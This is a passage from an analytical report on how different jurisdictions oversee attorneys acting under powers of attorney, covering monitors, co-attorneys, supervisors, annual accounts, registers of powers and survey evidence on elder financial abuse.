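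The monitor also has no obligation to check on the agent. According to the current text in FindLaw's *Appointment of monitor*, the law imposes no fiduciary duty on monitors. A friend may be more willing to serve without that duty, since a missed theft is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. But the principal may then rely on a monitor who never asks for an account statement.

British Columbia expects more of the monitors it requires for many representation agreements, a separate kind of appointment. These monitors must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the representative is complying with the law, and promptly tell the Public Guardian and Trustee if they have reason to think otherwise. The Law Commission of Ontario described this model in its 2015 interim report, and its summary of draft recommendations proposed a similar duty for monitors of attorneys in Ontario.

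The final version, in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Legal Capacity, Decision-making and Guardianship* (2017), kept the monitor optional and let the monitor visit the principal and review the attorney's accounts. The visits could matter as much as the accounts. A visitor to Alma's nursing home in Oldham, for example, could have asked why most of her clothes were hand-me-downs when she had money of her own.

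The Commission also proposed a Notice of Attorney Acting, which the attorney would have to deliver when first using the power. It would go to the principal, the principal's spouse, any previous attorney, any monitor and anyone else named in the document. Before acting, the attorney would have to sign a Statement of Commitment accepting the legal responsibilities of the role.

Law reformers disagreed about when such a notice should go out. Nova Scotia's commission wanted it sent when the principal became incapable, reasoning that a capable principal did not need this protection. The Law Commission of Ontario preferred to have it sent when the attorney first used the power, because the principal may never be formally declared incapable. Ontario's choice is better for catching theft because it warns relatives when money can start to move and doesn't depend on a dishonest attorney admitting that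 the principal's mind is failing.

Ontario's commission rejected a compulsory registry, regular reports and random audits, partly because of their cost and the burden on honest families. It admitted it had little evidence on how often attorneys misused their powers. It therefore based its case for monitors on the support of families and people with disabilities during consultation, not on a measured reduction in abuse.

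### Two siblings, two signatures

A co-attorney has more power than a monitor. In England, attorneys appointed "jointly" must all agree before any of them can act, while those appointed "jointly and severally" can act together or alone. The bus driver appointed his son and daughter jointly and severally.

Suppose a father now has dementia and £60,000 in savings, and his daughter wants to transfer £15,000 to herself. If he had appointed her and her brother as joint attorneys, she could not lawfully make the transfer unless her brother agreed, and he could ask what the money was for and refuse. Joint appointment is the only arrangement a principal can choose that requires a second person to agree to each payment.

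It can also stop payments that the father needs. If his boiler fails while his son is at sea, his daughter cannot use his savings alone to pay for the repair. If the siblings disagree about selling his house to pay for care, neither can sell it, and they may have to ask the Court of Protection to decide. The death or bankruptcy of one joint attorney can end the whole appointment unless the LPA provides a replacement, and by then the father may lack the capacity to make a new LPA.

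Under the arrangement the father actually chose, the daughter can transfer the £15,000 by herself. Her brother has the same authority over the account, so he can ask for the statements and report her to the OPG if he thinks to check, but he can't block the transfer. The arrangement lets either of them pay the bills while the other is away, but it also means that either could steal from their father.

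An LPA can also require attorneys to make some decisions jointly and let them make others separately. The father could have required both children's signatures to sell the house while letting either child pay the gas bill. That would have protected his largest asset without much inconvenience, but it would not have protected the £15,000.

The American model Act, as enacted by the D.C. Council, lets each co-attorney act independently unless the document provides otherwise. Under section 111, a co-attorney who actually knows that another is breaching their duties, or is about to, must tell the principal. If the principal is incapacitated, the co-attorney must take reasonable steps to protect them.

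If the same family lived in Washington, the daughter might take $15,000 in March. Her brother sees the transfer in April, knows it is theft and says nothing. In June she takes another $20,000. He could be liable for the $20,000 if speaking up in April would have prevented the second theft, but not for the $15,000 she had already taken.

If he had never opened a statement, he would not have known about the first theft. Section 111 would then probably not make him liable for the second, because it requires actual knowledge, not suspicion or carelessness. He might still have breached his own duty of care, but that is harder to prove. The rule is fair to a co-attorney who lives far away and has never used the power, but it also puts a co-attorney who checks the statements at greater risk of liability than one who does not.

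Joint authority has a similar weakness if one co-attorney signs whatever the other sends. British Columbia nevertheless doesn't require a monitor when two representatives must act jointly. That is reasonable if the two are independent of each other, but much less so if they are a couple who share a bank account or siblings who have agreed to divide the money.

### Supervisors appointed by a court

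Japan makes supervision mandatory. A person can sign a voluntary guardianship contract while capable, but the chosen guardian's authority begins only when a family court appoints a supervisor, who checks the guardian's work and reports to the court. The guardian's spouse, siblings, parents and children cannot serve as supervisor, which rules out some of the people most likely to cover up a theft.

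A supervisor therefore watches every active guardian from the first day, even when the principal is an isolated widow with nobody to name as a monitor. Families have to apply to a court and often pay the supervisor a fee, even if they manage the money well. If the principal has also signed an ordinary mandate, the person holding it can already act and may put off asking for a supervisor. English attorneys had the same reason to delay registering an EPA.

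Under section 1820 of Germany's Civil Code, in force since 2023, a court can appoint a supervisor only if the principal can no longer check the attorney and there are concrete signs that the attorney is ignoring the agreement or the principal's wishes. This spares honest families the expense of a supervisor, but someone has to report those signs to the court.

| | When they look | What they can see | What they can do |
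|---|---|---|---|
| Notified person, England | Before registration | Notice of the application | Object within three weeks |
| Monitor, New York | Whenever they choose | The attorney's records and the bank's | Ask a court to compel the records |
| Monitor, Ontario's proposal | Once the attorney is acting | The accounts, and the principal in person | Question the attorney and raise concerns |
| Joint attorney | Before each transaction | The principal's finances | Refuse to agree |
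| Attorney who can act alone | Whenever they choose | The principal's finances | Complain, but not veto |
| Supervisor, Japan | From the start of the guardian's authority | The guardian's records | Report to the court |
| Supervisor, Germany | After signs of misconduct | The attorney's records | Enforce the principal's rights |

### Finding the right person

People who most need a monitor may have nobody to ask. Participants in Ontario's consultations said it can be hard to find one trusted person to act as attorney, let alone a second to monitor the attorney. The English ministry likewise found that isolated people had fewer people they could name to be notified. This is a strong reason to keep these roles optional, but optional roles will do least for an isolated widow whose only child is her attorney.

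A monitor can also have a financial interest. Suppose a mother's son is her attorney and her daughter is the monitor, and each expects to inherit half of what is left. The daughter has good reason to catch her brother stealing, but equally good reason to object when he spends £900 a week on carers, because half of that money would otherwise come to her. If the two already dislike each other, she could demand records every month to punish him.

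One participant in a focus group for people with mental health disabilities warned that monitors could become too adversarial and wanted ethical guidelines for them. The Law Commission of Ontario required a monitor from outside the family, with no conflict of interest, for a separate arrangement in which a supporter helps someone make their own decisions. It did not require an attorney's monitor to be as independent, although an attorney can usually do far more damage than a supporter.

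Bank records can reveal debts, medical treatment and gifts to one child that the others don't know about, so sharing them reduces the principal's privacy. How much this matters depends largely on whether the principal chose the person who sees them. Manitoba requires an attorney to account to the nearest relative each year if the principal named nobody to receive the accounts, so a woman's accounts could go to a brother she has avoided for decades. Ontario's commission thought such a default too risky, and its 2015 draft let principals block notices to particular relatives.

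A principal who has a choice of monitor will usually do better with a friend or accountant who will inherit nothing than with a rival heir. The principal could ask the monitor to get statements directly from the bank every few months, and write the request into the document so that the attorney expects it.

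## 2006 to 2026: from accounts on request to yearly reports

A monitor can check an attorney's accounts only if the attorney has kept them. Under American and English law, attorneys are expected to keep records but usually do not have to submit them until somebody asks. Court-appointed deputies must report every year, and since 2023 Ireland has required the same of attorneys.

### What a useful record contains

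Section 114 of the model Act, as enacted by the D.C. Council, sets no format for the attorney's record of receipts and payments and does not mention keeping invoices. The English Code of Practice, issued under the 2005 Act, is similarly relaxed. Bank statements may be enough if the principal's affairs are simple, but the accounts should be more detailed if the affairs are more complicated. Under the Code, attorneys should also keep the principal's money separate from their own, although a couple who have always shared an account may be able to keep sharing it.

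A good record can still be short. Suppose the retired bus driver now has dementia and his daughter keeps this ledger of his current account for May.

| Date | Entry | In | Out | Balance | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Opening balance | | | £6,200 | Bank statement |
| 3 May | Pensions | £1,450 | | £7,650 | Bank statement |
| 7 May | Care agency, April | | £1,100 | £6,550 | Invoice |
| 12 May | To daughter's account, "shopping and bills" | | £900 | £5,650 | None |
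| 20 May | To grandson, deposit on a car | | £2,500 | £3,150 | None |
| 28 May | Cash for barber and taxis | | £60 | £3,090 | Two receipts |

The £900 is now mixed with the daughter's wages. She may have spent all of it on her father's food, but nobody can confirm that from the ledger. A separate card for his shopping would have avoided the problem. The car deposit is a gift. Unless it marked a birthday or another customary occasion, it falls outside the limit in section 12 of the 2005 Act, and it looks large for a man with £6,200 in the account.

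The running balance makes it harder to leave out transactions. If the daughter had omitted the gift, her ledger would have ended the month at £5,590 while the bank statement showed £3,090. She could have hidden it better by calling it a boiler repair, because the totals would then have matched. Only someone who asked for the invoice or checked who had received the money would have found out.

### Accounts on request

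Under section 114(h), the attorney has to show the record only if a court orders it or an entitled party asks. Those entitled to ask are the principal, a guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for the principal, and a government agency with authority to protect the principal's welfare. After the principal's death, the personal representative or successor in interest of the estate can also ask. The principal can change these rules in the power of attorney.

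The list leaves out the principal's children, and also the neighbour who could petition a court about the attorney's conduct. A daughter who suspects her brother must take him to court or persuade a public agency to ask for the record. He then has 30 days to produce it, or 60 if he explains in writing within the first 30 why he needs longer. The request warns him that somebody is looking, and section 114(h) does not freeze the account in the meantime. The short list protects principals from prying heirs and works well while the principal can request the record herself, but once she can't, it mostly helps people an agency is already worried about.

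England has no equivalent list. The Court of Protection can order an attorney to produce accounts, and the OPG can demand records if it has reason to suspect misconduct. Western Australia also treats private and court appointments differently. According to Mondaq's *Enduring power of attorney responsibilities and risks*, attorneys there must keep accurate accounts but nobody routinely checks them, while the Public Trustee examines private administrators' accounts every year.

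### North Carolina's accounts after incapacity

North Carolina used to require more. Under section 32A-11 of its General Statutes, an attorney who continued to act after the principal lost capacity had to file a copy of the power with the clerk of the superior court within 30 days of registering it. The attorney then had to file an inventory of the principal's property, yearly accounts and a final account. The clerk could compel an attorney to file these and could audit them.

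But the principal could waive the inventory and accounts in the document itself, and a power with that waiver did not have to be filed with the clerk. A son who planned to steal from his mother would have good reason to suggest the waiver, and if she trusted him, she would see little need to burden him with court paperwork. The state's repeal of the rule took effect on 1 January 2018, along with its version of the Uniform Act, and attorneys there now account on request.

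### Deputies and their bonds

An English deputy cannot opt out of supervision. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG SCIE Webinar September 2025* (2025) describes a settling-in call after the appointment, a visit from a Court of Protection visitor, support from a case manager and a review of the deputy's annual report, which covers the deputy's decisions and how they have managed the person's affairs.

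The Office of the Public Guardian had a supervision caseload of 66,486 people in 2025 to 2026. It obtained annual reports an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. Reviewing them took 22 working days against a target of 15, a delay the office blames mainly on staffing and a growing caseload. It had also given priority to new lay deputies and the most vulnerable people.

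Even when a deputy submits his yearly report on time, it may not alert the OPG to a theft for more than a year. Suppose a deputy's reporting year starts in April 2025 and he takes £20,000 that month. If submission and review took the average time, his report would arrive in May 2026 and the OPG would finish reviewing it in June, 14 months after the theft. A visit might reveal the problem earlier if the visitor noticed unpaid bills or a bare fridge. The OPG commissioned 10,647 visits in 2025 to 2026, down from 12,388 the year before, including visits to principals and attorneys as well as to people with deputies.

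Because the theft may come to light so late, it matters whether anyone can repay the money. Under section 19 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the court can require a deputy to give security, normally a bond from an insurer, whose premium is paid from the person's own funds. If the deputy steals, the court can call in the bond. The insurer then pays up to the agreed amount and can try to recover that money from the deputy. If the deputy stole £130,000 and the bond was for £100,000, the victim would still have to pursue the deputy for the other £30,000.

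Attorneys give no such bond, so if the bus driver's daughter took £130,000 and spent it, he could win a judgment against her for the full sum and recover nothing.

### Ireland asks attorneys to report

Ireland has applied much of this supervision to attorneys whom principals choose. A principal registers an enduring power while still capable, but the power takes effect only after the Director of the Decision Support Service, a public agency, accepts the attorney's notification that the principal lacks capacity. An attorney therefore can't avoid supervision by keeping quiet about the principal's decline, as English attorneys could under the 1985 Act.

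Under the current text of section 75 in the Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), an attorney for property and affairs must send the Director a schedule of the principal's assets and liabilities, with a forecast of income and spending, within three months of the accepted notification. The attorney must also submit a report within 12 months and at least yearly after that, including the accounts and everything the attorney has claimed or received in costs, expenses and pay. The Director or an official visitor can also inspect the accounts at any reasonable time.

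The opening schedule may be the most useful part, because a reviewer who knows that the principal started with €80,000 can ask where it went. The *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), as preserved in the Irish Statute Book, counted the three months from registration. Under amendments in force since April 2023, they run from when the notification is accepted, so an attorney has nothing to report while the principal stays well.

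If an attorney fails to report, the Director must set a new deadline. If the attorney misses that too, the Director can give directions or, after consulting the attorney and where appropriate the principal, remove the attorney. The attorney or the principal then has 21 days to appeal to the court. In England, the OPG has to ask the Court of Protection to remove an attorney.

There is little evidence yet of how well attorneys comply. According to gov.ie's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, the service has registered more than 5,000 enduring powers since April 2023, but few have taken effect. In 2024 the Mental Health Commission, which runs the service, supervised 48 attorneys acting under 31 powers and approved four of their initial reports. Some powers had probably taken effect too late in the year for a report to be due, and staff may still have been reviewing other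 reports, so the figure does not show that the remaining attorneys broke the rules.

Only three of the 30 complaints the service received that year came from its own supervision team, and they could have concerned any kind of appointment, including those made by a court. But such complaints could help an isolated widow most, because they don't depend on a relative noticing that something is wrong.

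The Law Society of Ireland's *Review of DSS notes digital 'challenges'* (2026) reports that independent reviewers want the government to re-examine the legal definition of "property and affairs", partly to ensure comprehensive financial oversight. An attorney has to send a schedule and accounts only if the power covers property and affairs, so the definition may leave a gap in that oversight.

### When the accounts do not arrive

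If an attorney ordered to account provides nothing, or only a page of round numbers, the court can remove the attorney and order repayment. Under section 117 of the American model Act, an attorney who breaks the Act's rules must restore the principal's property to the value it would otherwise have had, and repay any of the attorney's legal costs that were paid from the principal's money.

Courts can also draw an adverse inference. If the bus driver's daughter can't explain the £900, a judge may infer that she didn't spend it on her father, because she was responsible for keeping proof. Without that rule, an attorney would be better off throwing receipts away.

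Missing accounts can mean theft, but do not always, as two cases described by the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) show. In one, a local authority suspected that attorneys were making large gifts from the principal's money and neglecting the principal's care. The attorneys gave the OPG no accounts, so it obtained evidence from the financial institutions. The principal was in debt, and the OPG concluded that misappropriation was more likely than not. The Court of Protection revoked both lasting powers of attorney (LPAs) and appointed a deputy.

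In the other case, a care home served an eviction notice because the attorneys had neither paid the fees nor supplied financial information. The OPG found no abuse. The attorneys had been overwhelmed by the decision whether to sell the principal's house. They agreed to defer the payment against the property, and the principal stayed in the care home. Both sets of attorneys had failed to supply information, and the OPG could tell the two cases apart only by examining the finances.

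### Lush's case for deputies

Denzil Lush thought these checks should be in place from the start. The Law Gazette reports that Lush, who had decided 6,000 power of attorney cases as a judge, believed that a lack of transparency lets suspicion build within families until it "explodes". A court-appointed deputy, by contrast, must list the person's assets, file annual accounts and provide a bond. Lush accused the Ministry of Justice of promoting powers of attorney so hard that it had "demonised" deputyship.

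The point about suspicion holds even if theft is rare. An honest daughter who has kept accounts can answer her brother's questions before they become accusations. But a deputy's annual report goes to the OPG, so the brother may never see it.

Deputyship is also expensive. At the 2017 fees that Butler Cole reported, eight years would cost £2,960 in application and supervision fees, plus the bond premium, whereas registering an LPA costs £92. A professional deputy also charges for the work. An official reads about the person's spending every year. The court chooses the deputy, at a time when the person may no longer be able to express a preference. If no relative is suitable, the court may appoint a solicitor from the OPG's panel, which grew from 52 members to 127 in January 2026.

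A deputy also cannot do everything that an attorney does. Butler-Cole points out that people also use LPAs because they are going abroad, have a physical impairment or have lost interest in managing their money. The court could not appoint a deputy for somebody who still has the capacity to make decisions about their money.

Lush's experience came from disputes that had reached a court, so it is a poor guide to families who never needed one. The comparison is also between procedures rather than losses, and the American lawyers surveyed in the 1990s had come across abuse by guardians almost as often as abuse by attorneys. The Law Society's president replied that a solicitor's advice could help prevent abuse, but advice at signing does not produce accounts ten years later. Lush's arguments for the list of assets and the bond were stronger than his argument about who should choose the person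 in charge. Ireland now requires the list and still lets the principal choose.

### Which attorneys should report

The register for England and Wales holds 10.6 million powers, about 160 times the OPG's supervision caseload. If every attorney filed a yearly report that took an hour to review, the OPG would need roughly 6,600 more full-time staff. If it charged each principal the £320 that deputyship usually cost in 2017, the total would be £3.4 billion a year.

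Those figures greatly overstate the need. Many of the powers concern only health and welfare, and many others belong to people who still manage their own money or have died. If half of the registered powers cover money and attorneys are using a tenth of those for someone who has lost capacity, about 531,000 powers would remain, or eight times the present caseload. The true number is unknown because English attorneys don't have to tell the OPG when they start acting. A duty to notify, like Ireland's, would have to come before any duty to report.

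The OPG could then check a random sample. Reviewing 1% of those 531,000 powers each year would mean about 5,300 reviews. An attorney who served for eight years would have only about an 8% chance of being selected, which might not deter someone in serious debt. But the reviews would also help the OPG estimate how common abuse is. If they found it in 1% of cases, the true rate of detectable abuse would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.3%. That would be much better evidence than lawyers' guesses, although it would not include well-disguised thefts.

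Alternatively, the OPG could concentrate on the attorneys who seem most likely to cause harm. It already adjusts its scrutiny of deputies to the risk, and it sometimes ends an investigation by asking an attorney for a revised account a few months later. For attorneys, it could start with facts already on the LPA, such as whether there is only one attorney and nobody to be notified, and add reports of unpaid care fees. However, officials would base these criteria on the thefts they know about. Checking a small random sample of attorneys as well would show what the criteria missed.

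Ontario objected that random audits burden honest families. The same objection applies to a risk-based system, because a widow's only son could meet the criteria without having done anything wrong. The OPG could begin by asking him for a list of her assets and three months of bank statements, and require full accounts only if something in them needed explaining.

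## 2001 to 2026: registers of powers of attorney in other countries

Officials need a list of attorneys before they can check a sample of them. The English register names every attorney under an LPA but does not show which have started to act. Registers in other countries differ from the English one in whether registration is compulsory, whether it happens at signing or when the principal loses capacity, and who can search the entries.

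| Place | Compulsory? | Time of entry | Who can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Yes, before any use | Usually soon after signing | The public, for a fee |
| Singapore | Yes, before any use | After signing | People who apply to the Public Guardian |
| Ireland | Yes, before any use | After signing, with a second notification at incapacity | Approved bodies and people with a legitimate interest |
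| Hong Kong | Yes, once the principal is losing capacity | At incapacity | People who apply to the High Court registry |
| Germany | No | Whenever the principal chooses | Guardianship courts and treating doctors |
| US counties | Mostly only for dealings in land | When the attorney sells or mortgages land | The public |
| Tasmania | Yes, before any use | After signing | People who ask the land titles office |
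| Victoria | No register | | |
| Other Australian states and territories | Only for dealings in land | Before the attorney deals in land | People who ask the land titles office |

### Registration at signing, at incapacity, or both

Scotland has required registration since April 2001, under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000. According to *Doctors & solicitors*, by the Office of the Public Guardian in Scotland, an attorney for money or property can start acting as soon as the power is registered, unless the document delays this until the principal becomes incapable. Before a principal can revoke or amend a registered power, a lawyer or doctor must interview them and confirm that they have the capacity to do so. This makes it less likely that a power will be removed from the register because of a deed the principal could not understand, as may have happened to SED in England, but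 it also adds a step for a capable principal who wants to dismiss an attorney quickly.

Singapore also requires registration before use, and since November 2022 most people have made and registered their powers online. An attorney there can act only once the principal lacks capacity, so a bank that finds the power on the register still needs medical evidence of the principal's incapacity.

Hong Kong kept the arrangement that England gave up in 2007, except that the attorney applies to the High Court. It has the same weakness, but a doctor and a solicitor must both witness the principal's signature, much as the English Law Commission proposed in 1993.

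Ireland's second step, the notification at incapacity, tells the Decision Support Service which attorneys are acting. The English and Scottish registers cannot show this.

Germany's Federal Chamber of Notaries keeps a register so that a court considering whether to appoint a guardian can find out if the person has already appointed an attorney, but banks cannot search it. An entry identifies the parties and may record where the original document is. The Chamber does not store the document or check that it is valid.

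American counties record powers of attorney mainly because a buyer of land needs proof that the person who signed the deed had authority. The recorded copy is public, but it is of little use to a bank that doesn't know which county to search. A principal who owns no land may never record a power of attorney.

### Eight sets of laws in Australia

Australia has debated a national register for almost twenty years. Each state and territory makes its own laws on enduring powers, as durable powers are called there. *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, lists the documents available in each. For example, New South Wales uses one document for money and another for medical and personal decisions. The Northern Territory replaced its enduring power with an "advance personal plan" in 2014.

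Registration rules also differ. The Attorney-General's Department's *Enhancing protections relating to the use of Enduring Power of Attorney instruments* (2020), a federal study of the costs and benefits of a register, explains that in Tasmania an enduring power has no force until the land titles office registers it, for a fee of $146.61. Victoria has no registration, and elsewhere attorneys have to register the power only to deal in land. Most transactions by attorneys go through banks, which have no quick way to check whether a power from any state is still current.

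Nobody knows how many enduring powers Australians have made. The department guessed 1.3 to 1.5 million, partly by assuming that 10% to 12% of people aged 65 to 74 had one. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Elder abuse in Australia*, based on a national survey of 7,000 people aged 65 and over, suggests that this share was far too low. It reports that 52% of them had granted an enduring power, as had 33% of those aged 65 to 69. About nine in ten of these powers covered money. Applying these rates to the department's figure of 3.7 million older Australians gives roughly 1.75 million financial powers, not counting those made by people under 65.

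### The 2017 proposal

The Australian Law Reform Commission (2017) recommended a compulsory national online register, to be set up once the states had agreed on consistent laws and a single model document. The register would hold only one current document of each type for each person, so a newly registered financial power would replace the old one. It would also list guardians and financial administrators appointed by tribunals, because families had sometimes moved a relative to another state to escape a guardianship order.

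Before first using the power, the attorney would have to notify the register's manager, who would automatically text or email the principal and anyone the principal had chosen. If a niece received the message and thought her aunt was still capable, she could question the attorney and then go to a tribunal. The message would serve the same purpose as the notice proposed in Ontario. However, an attorney could avoid notifying the manager unless banks refused to deal with attorneys who had not done so.

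As in England, the law would protect anyone who relied on the register if the document later proved invalid. The Commission also thought random checks of attorneys' accounts were worth considering once the register was running.

### Four objections

Critics told the Commission that a register would not reduce abuse enough to justify the burden, would discourage people from making powers of attorney, would cost too much and would expose private information.

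The Queensland Law Reform Commission rejected compulsory registration in 2010 because a register would not necessarily detect fraud or abuse. The Law Society of New South Wales also doubted that identifying attorneys would do much to prevent fraud or abuse. The federal department's plan supports these doubts, since officials would check that people had filled in and witnessed the form correctly, but not whether anyone had pressured the principal.

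Suppose a widow in Brisbane cancels her son's power and appoints her daughter, but is too frightened to tell him. He takes a certified copy of the old document to a bank in Sydney and asks for $20,000. With a national register, the bank could see that her daughter had replaced him and refuse the request. If the widow had never cancelled the power, the same search would confirm that he was her attorney, and he could take the money. The search might even make his theft easier if it led the cashier to ask fewer questions.

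So a register can show who holds a current power, provided people report changes promptly. That is enough to stop thefts by dismissed attorneys, or by people with forged documents that were never registered. But it does not stop an attorney with genuine authority from withdrawing cash or making gifts to himself.

Capacity Australia, an advocacy group, feared that a register would have a "chilling effect" on people making powers, leaving more of them with no legal arrangement or needing a tribunal. The Scottish figures are slightly reassuring. Scots registered about 38,000 powers in 2009–10 and, according to Scottish Legal News' *Scots registering powers of attorney in smaller numbers*, 50,373 in 2016. The 2016 figure was almost 18% below an earlier count of 61,184, but the register was already 15 years old and is unlikely to explain a sudden fall. These numbers show that many people will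 accept compulsory registration, but not how many more would have signed without it.

The cost of the register depends mainly on the registration fee. The department estimated that the register would cost $3 million to $8 million to build and up to $1 million a year in technology costs, but that registration fees could total as much as $56 million a year. The highest estimate assumes 280,000 registrations at $200 each, a fee based on what land offices charge. At $20 each, the total would be $5.6 million. The Commission pointed to Australia's online register of claims over cars and other movable property, which covers its costs with fees starting at $6.80. Registering an enduring power would almost certainly cost more than that, because staff would have to check each one.

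Privacy is harder to reconcile with the register's purpose. A list of powers that have started because of incapacity identifies people who may not notice a theft. The Commission therefore wanted to license banks, hospitals and other regular users, show each only what it needed, and log every search. The principal could also give particular relatives access. These controls would keep out fraudsters looking for victims, but they would also keep out a worried neighbour whom the principal had not named.

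### Ministers choose a register, then return to the laws

The banks had long wanted a register, and on 29 November 2019 the federal, state and territory attorneys-general agreed to create a compulsory one. The Australian Banking Association's *Mandatory national Power of Attorney register a win for older Australians* (2019) called the decision "a big leap forward". Three months later, the federal department compared compulsory registration with a voluntary register and doing nothing. It favoured acting at once and reviewing the results later, although it had no reliable estimate of the losses a register would prevent.

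Ministers consulted on the design in 2021. *Spotlight on powers of attorney*, by the law firm Maurice Blackburn, previewed the firm's submission, which said that greater transparency would deter many potential abusers. But that November the attorneys-general asked officials to look at alternative models by the end of 2022 (communiqué reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2021). In September 2023 they agreed to consult the public again, this time on making the state laws more consistent (barnoldlaw, 2023).

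The Commission had wanted that step first, and it has proved difficult. The 2023 consultation paper described keeping some local differences as "necessary and appropriate". Relationships Australia, a family services provider, objected that this was too vague and wanted governments to say when a local rule was worth the confusion it caused. The Queensland Public Advocate's *Model financial enduring powers of attorney law* offers common core provisions, and notes that people have discussed harmonising the laws for decades.

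Seven years after the 2019 decision, Australia still has no national register. All its governments launched a ten-year plan on elder abuse in March 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *New national plan sets 10-year vision to end the abuse and mistreatment* (2026), the Age Discrimination Commissioner, Robert Fitzgerald, asks them to give priority to consistent laws on enduring powers and to privacy changes that would let organisations share information about people at risk. His list of four actions does not include a register. Putting consistent laws first makes sense, because a bank that found a power on a national register would still have to know what that power allows in the state where the principal signed it.

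### What comparisons between countries can establish

No published study appears to have measured theft by attorneys before and after a country introduced a register, or to have isolated a register's effect by comparing places with and without one.

The Australian Law Reform Commission said there was evidence that registration had reduced fraud in Britain and Ireland. As an example, it cites a survey of attorneys in Scotland. Researchers approached 5,000 attorneys at random and asked how useful the powers had been and what barriers people had met. Of the 1,226 who replied, 59% had never used their powers. The survey is a poor test of whether theft has fallen, since attorneys who steal have little reason to reply and Scotland had already required registration for more than a decade. The Commission seems to have become more cautious. *Registration of enduring documents*, its earlier discussion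 paper, used the heading "A register would reduce abuse", and the final report changed "would" to "may".

The Commission also relied on *Protecting the Rights of Those With Dementia Through Mandatory Registration* (Ryan, Arnold and Bonython, 2015), which compared the law in several countries, including Scotland, Germany and Japan. Comparing laws can identify useful features, such as automatic notices, but it cannot show how much attorneys steal under each system.

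Abuse continues in Scotland, where registration is compulsory. After Denzil Lush criticised the English system in 2017, Scottish officials stressed their own safeguards. But Sandra McDonald, then Scotland's Public Guardian, soon cautioned readers against concluding that nobody abused powers there (McDonald (2017), in *Opinion*). The Herald describes a former police officer and his wife who were convicted in 2016 of stealing £60,000 from his elderly mother. One conviction does not show whether such thefts are rarer in Scotland than elsewhere.

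Counting reports of abuse would not settle the question either, because a register can change how many thefts people discover. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 attorneys steal each year, and relatives or banks report five of them. After the country introduces a register, only 15 steal, but people report ten of them because a nephew, for example, can now find out who controls his aunt's money. Reports have doubled although theft has fallen by a quarter. Reports could also have doubled if theft had stayed at 20.

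Tasmania is a better comparison than Scotland because it shares banks and a federal government with the rest of Australia. However, the national survey of older people cannot be used to compare Tasmania with other states, because its published figures on powers of attorney are not broken down by state. Nationally, 13% of people with an active power reported elder abuse, compared with 17% of those without one. This difference may simply reflect a greater willingness to appoint an attorney among people with trustworthy families. The survey also covered all kinds of abuse and excluded people in residential aged care.

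A breakdown by state would probably not have helped much. Tasmania has about 2% of Australia's population, so a proportionate sample would have included roughly 150 Tasmanians, of whom perhaps 70 had an active power. If 13% of those 70 reported abuse, the true rate could be between about 5% and 21%.

Researchers could better test whether registration reduces theft if a national register were introduced in stages. If some states joined two years before others, reviewers could examine the accounts of randomly chosen attorneys in both groups, before and after the first states joined, without waiting for complaints. They would need to review about 11,000 attorneys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in theft from 2% of attorneys to 1.5%.

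## 2007 to 2026: surveys and case files measure the abuse

No published study appears to have checked the accounts of a random sample of attorneys. Figures for abuse come instead from surveys of older people, court and social services files, and banks' reports of suspicious payments. They range from fewer than four investigations a year for every 10,000 powers on the English register to Denzil Lush's figure of abuse in one case in eight.

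### What older people report

Researchers at King's College London and the National Centre for Social Research published the main British survey in 2007. Dalley and colleagues compare it with the US National Elder Mistreatment Study of 2010. Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014) report the results of a New York State survey in *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
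|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2007 | Older people with capacity, in private households | Financial abuse by close family, friends or care workers | 0.7% in a year |
| US, 2010 | 5,777 people aged 60 and over, by telephone | Financial abuse by a family member | 5.2% in a year |
| New York, 2014 | 4,156 people aged 60 and over, cognitively intact and living in the community | Five kinds of financial exploitation | 2.7% in a year, 4.7% since turning 60 |

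An Irish survey in 2012 put the rate at 1.3% and identified adult children as the main abusers.

The New York survey counted only abuse by relatives, yet its rate is more than seven times the British one, which also covered friends and care workers. Different definitions are at least as likely to explain the gap as greater dishonesty in American families. The New York survey asked about stolen or misused money and property, pressure to give up rights or property, and impersonation to obtain property or services. It also asked whether people in the household contributed too little towards expenses, and whether the respondent was destitute and got no help from family or friends. A grandson who lives with his grandmother and never pays for food could therefore count as exploiting her, even if he has never taken money from her bank account.

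The New York figures also suggest that much of the abuse lasts for years. If a different 2.7% of people became victims every year, about 24% would have experienced exploitation within ten years of turning 60, not 4.7%. Either the same people lose money year after year or many victims forget or conceal what happened. If the abuse persists, a check that catches it early could prevent years of losses.

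People who needed help with at least one everyday task, such as shopping or handling money, were about 1.7 times as likely as others to report exploitation in the past year. They are also the most likely to rely on an attorney. But the rates in the table do not separate theft under a power of attorney from theft by a relative with a borrowed bank card.

Australia's national survey found a slightly lower rate of abuse among people with an active power of attorney, but the power itself may explain little of the difference. The Australian Institute of Family Studies found a similar gap for wills, with 14% of people who had a will reporting abuse, compared with 20% of those without one. A will gives nobody authority over its maker's money while the maker is alive, so it can hardly explain the gap. People who arrange their affairs probably differ from those who don't in other ways, such as wealth.

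### The people the surveys leave out

The British and New York surveys excluded people who lacked capacity or had cognitive impairments, and the British and Australian ones excluded residents of care homes. These exclusions matter much more for powers of attorney than for elder abuse in general.

Suppose that 800 of every 10,000 older people can no longer manage their money. If 10% of them suffer financial abuse in a year, and 2% of the other 9,200 do, there are 80 victims in the first group and 184 in the second, or 2.6% of the whole population. A survey that leaves out the 800 would give a rate of 2%, which is close to the overall rate but only a fifth of the rate among people who can no longer supervise an attorney.

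Social services files include people who lack mental capacity. Dalley and colleagues studied one London borough, where 69% of the people referred to the council over financial risk lacked capacity. About half of them were younger adults, such as people with learning disabilities, whom surveys of older people would have missed regardless of capacity. The council found the concern at least partly justified in a third of the cases it concluded. However, the files omit anyone who was never referred to the council.

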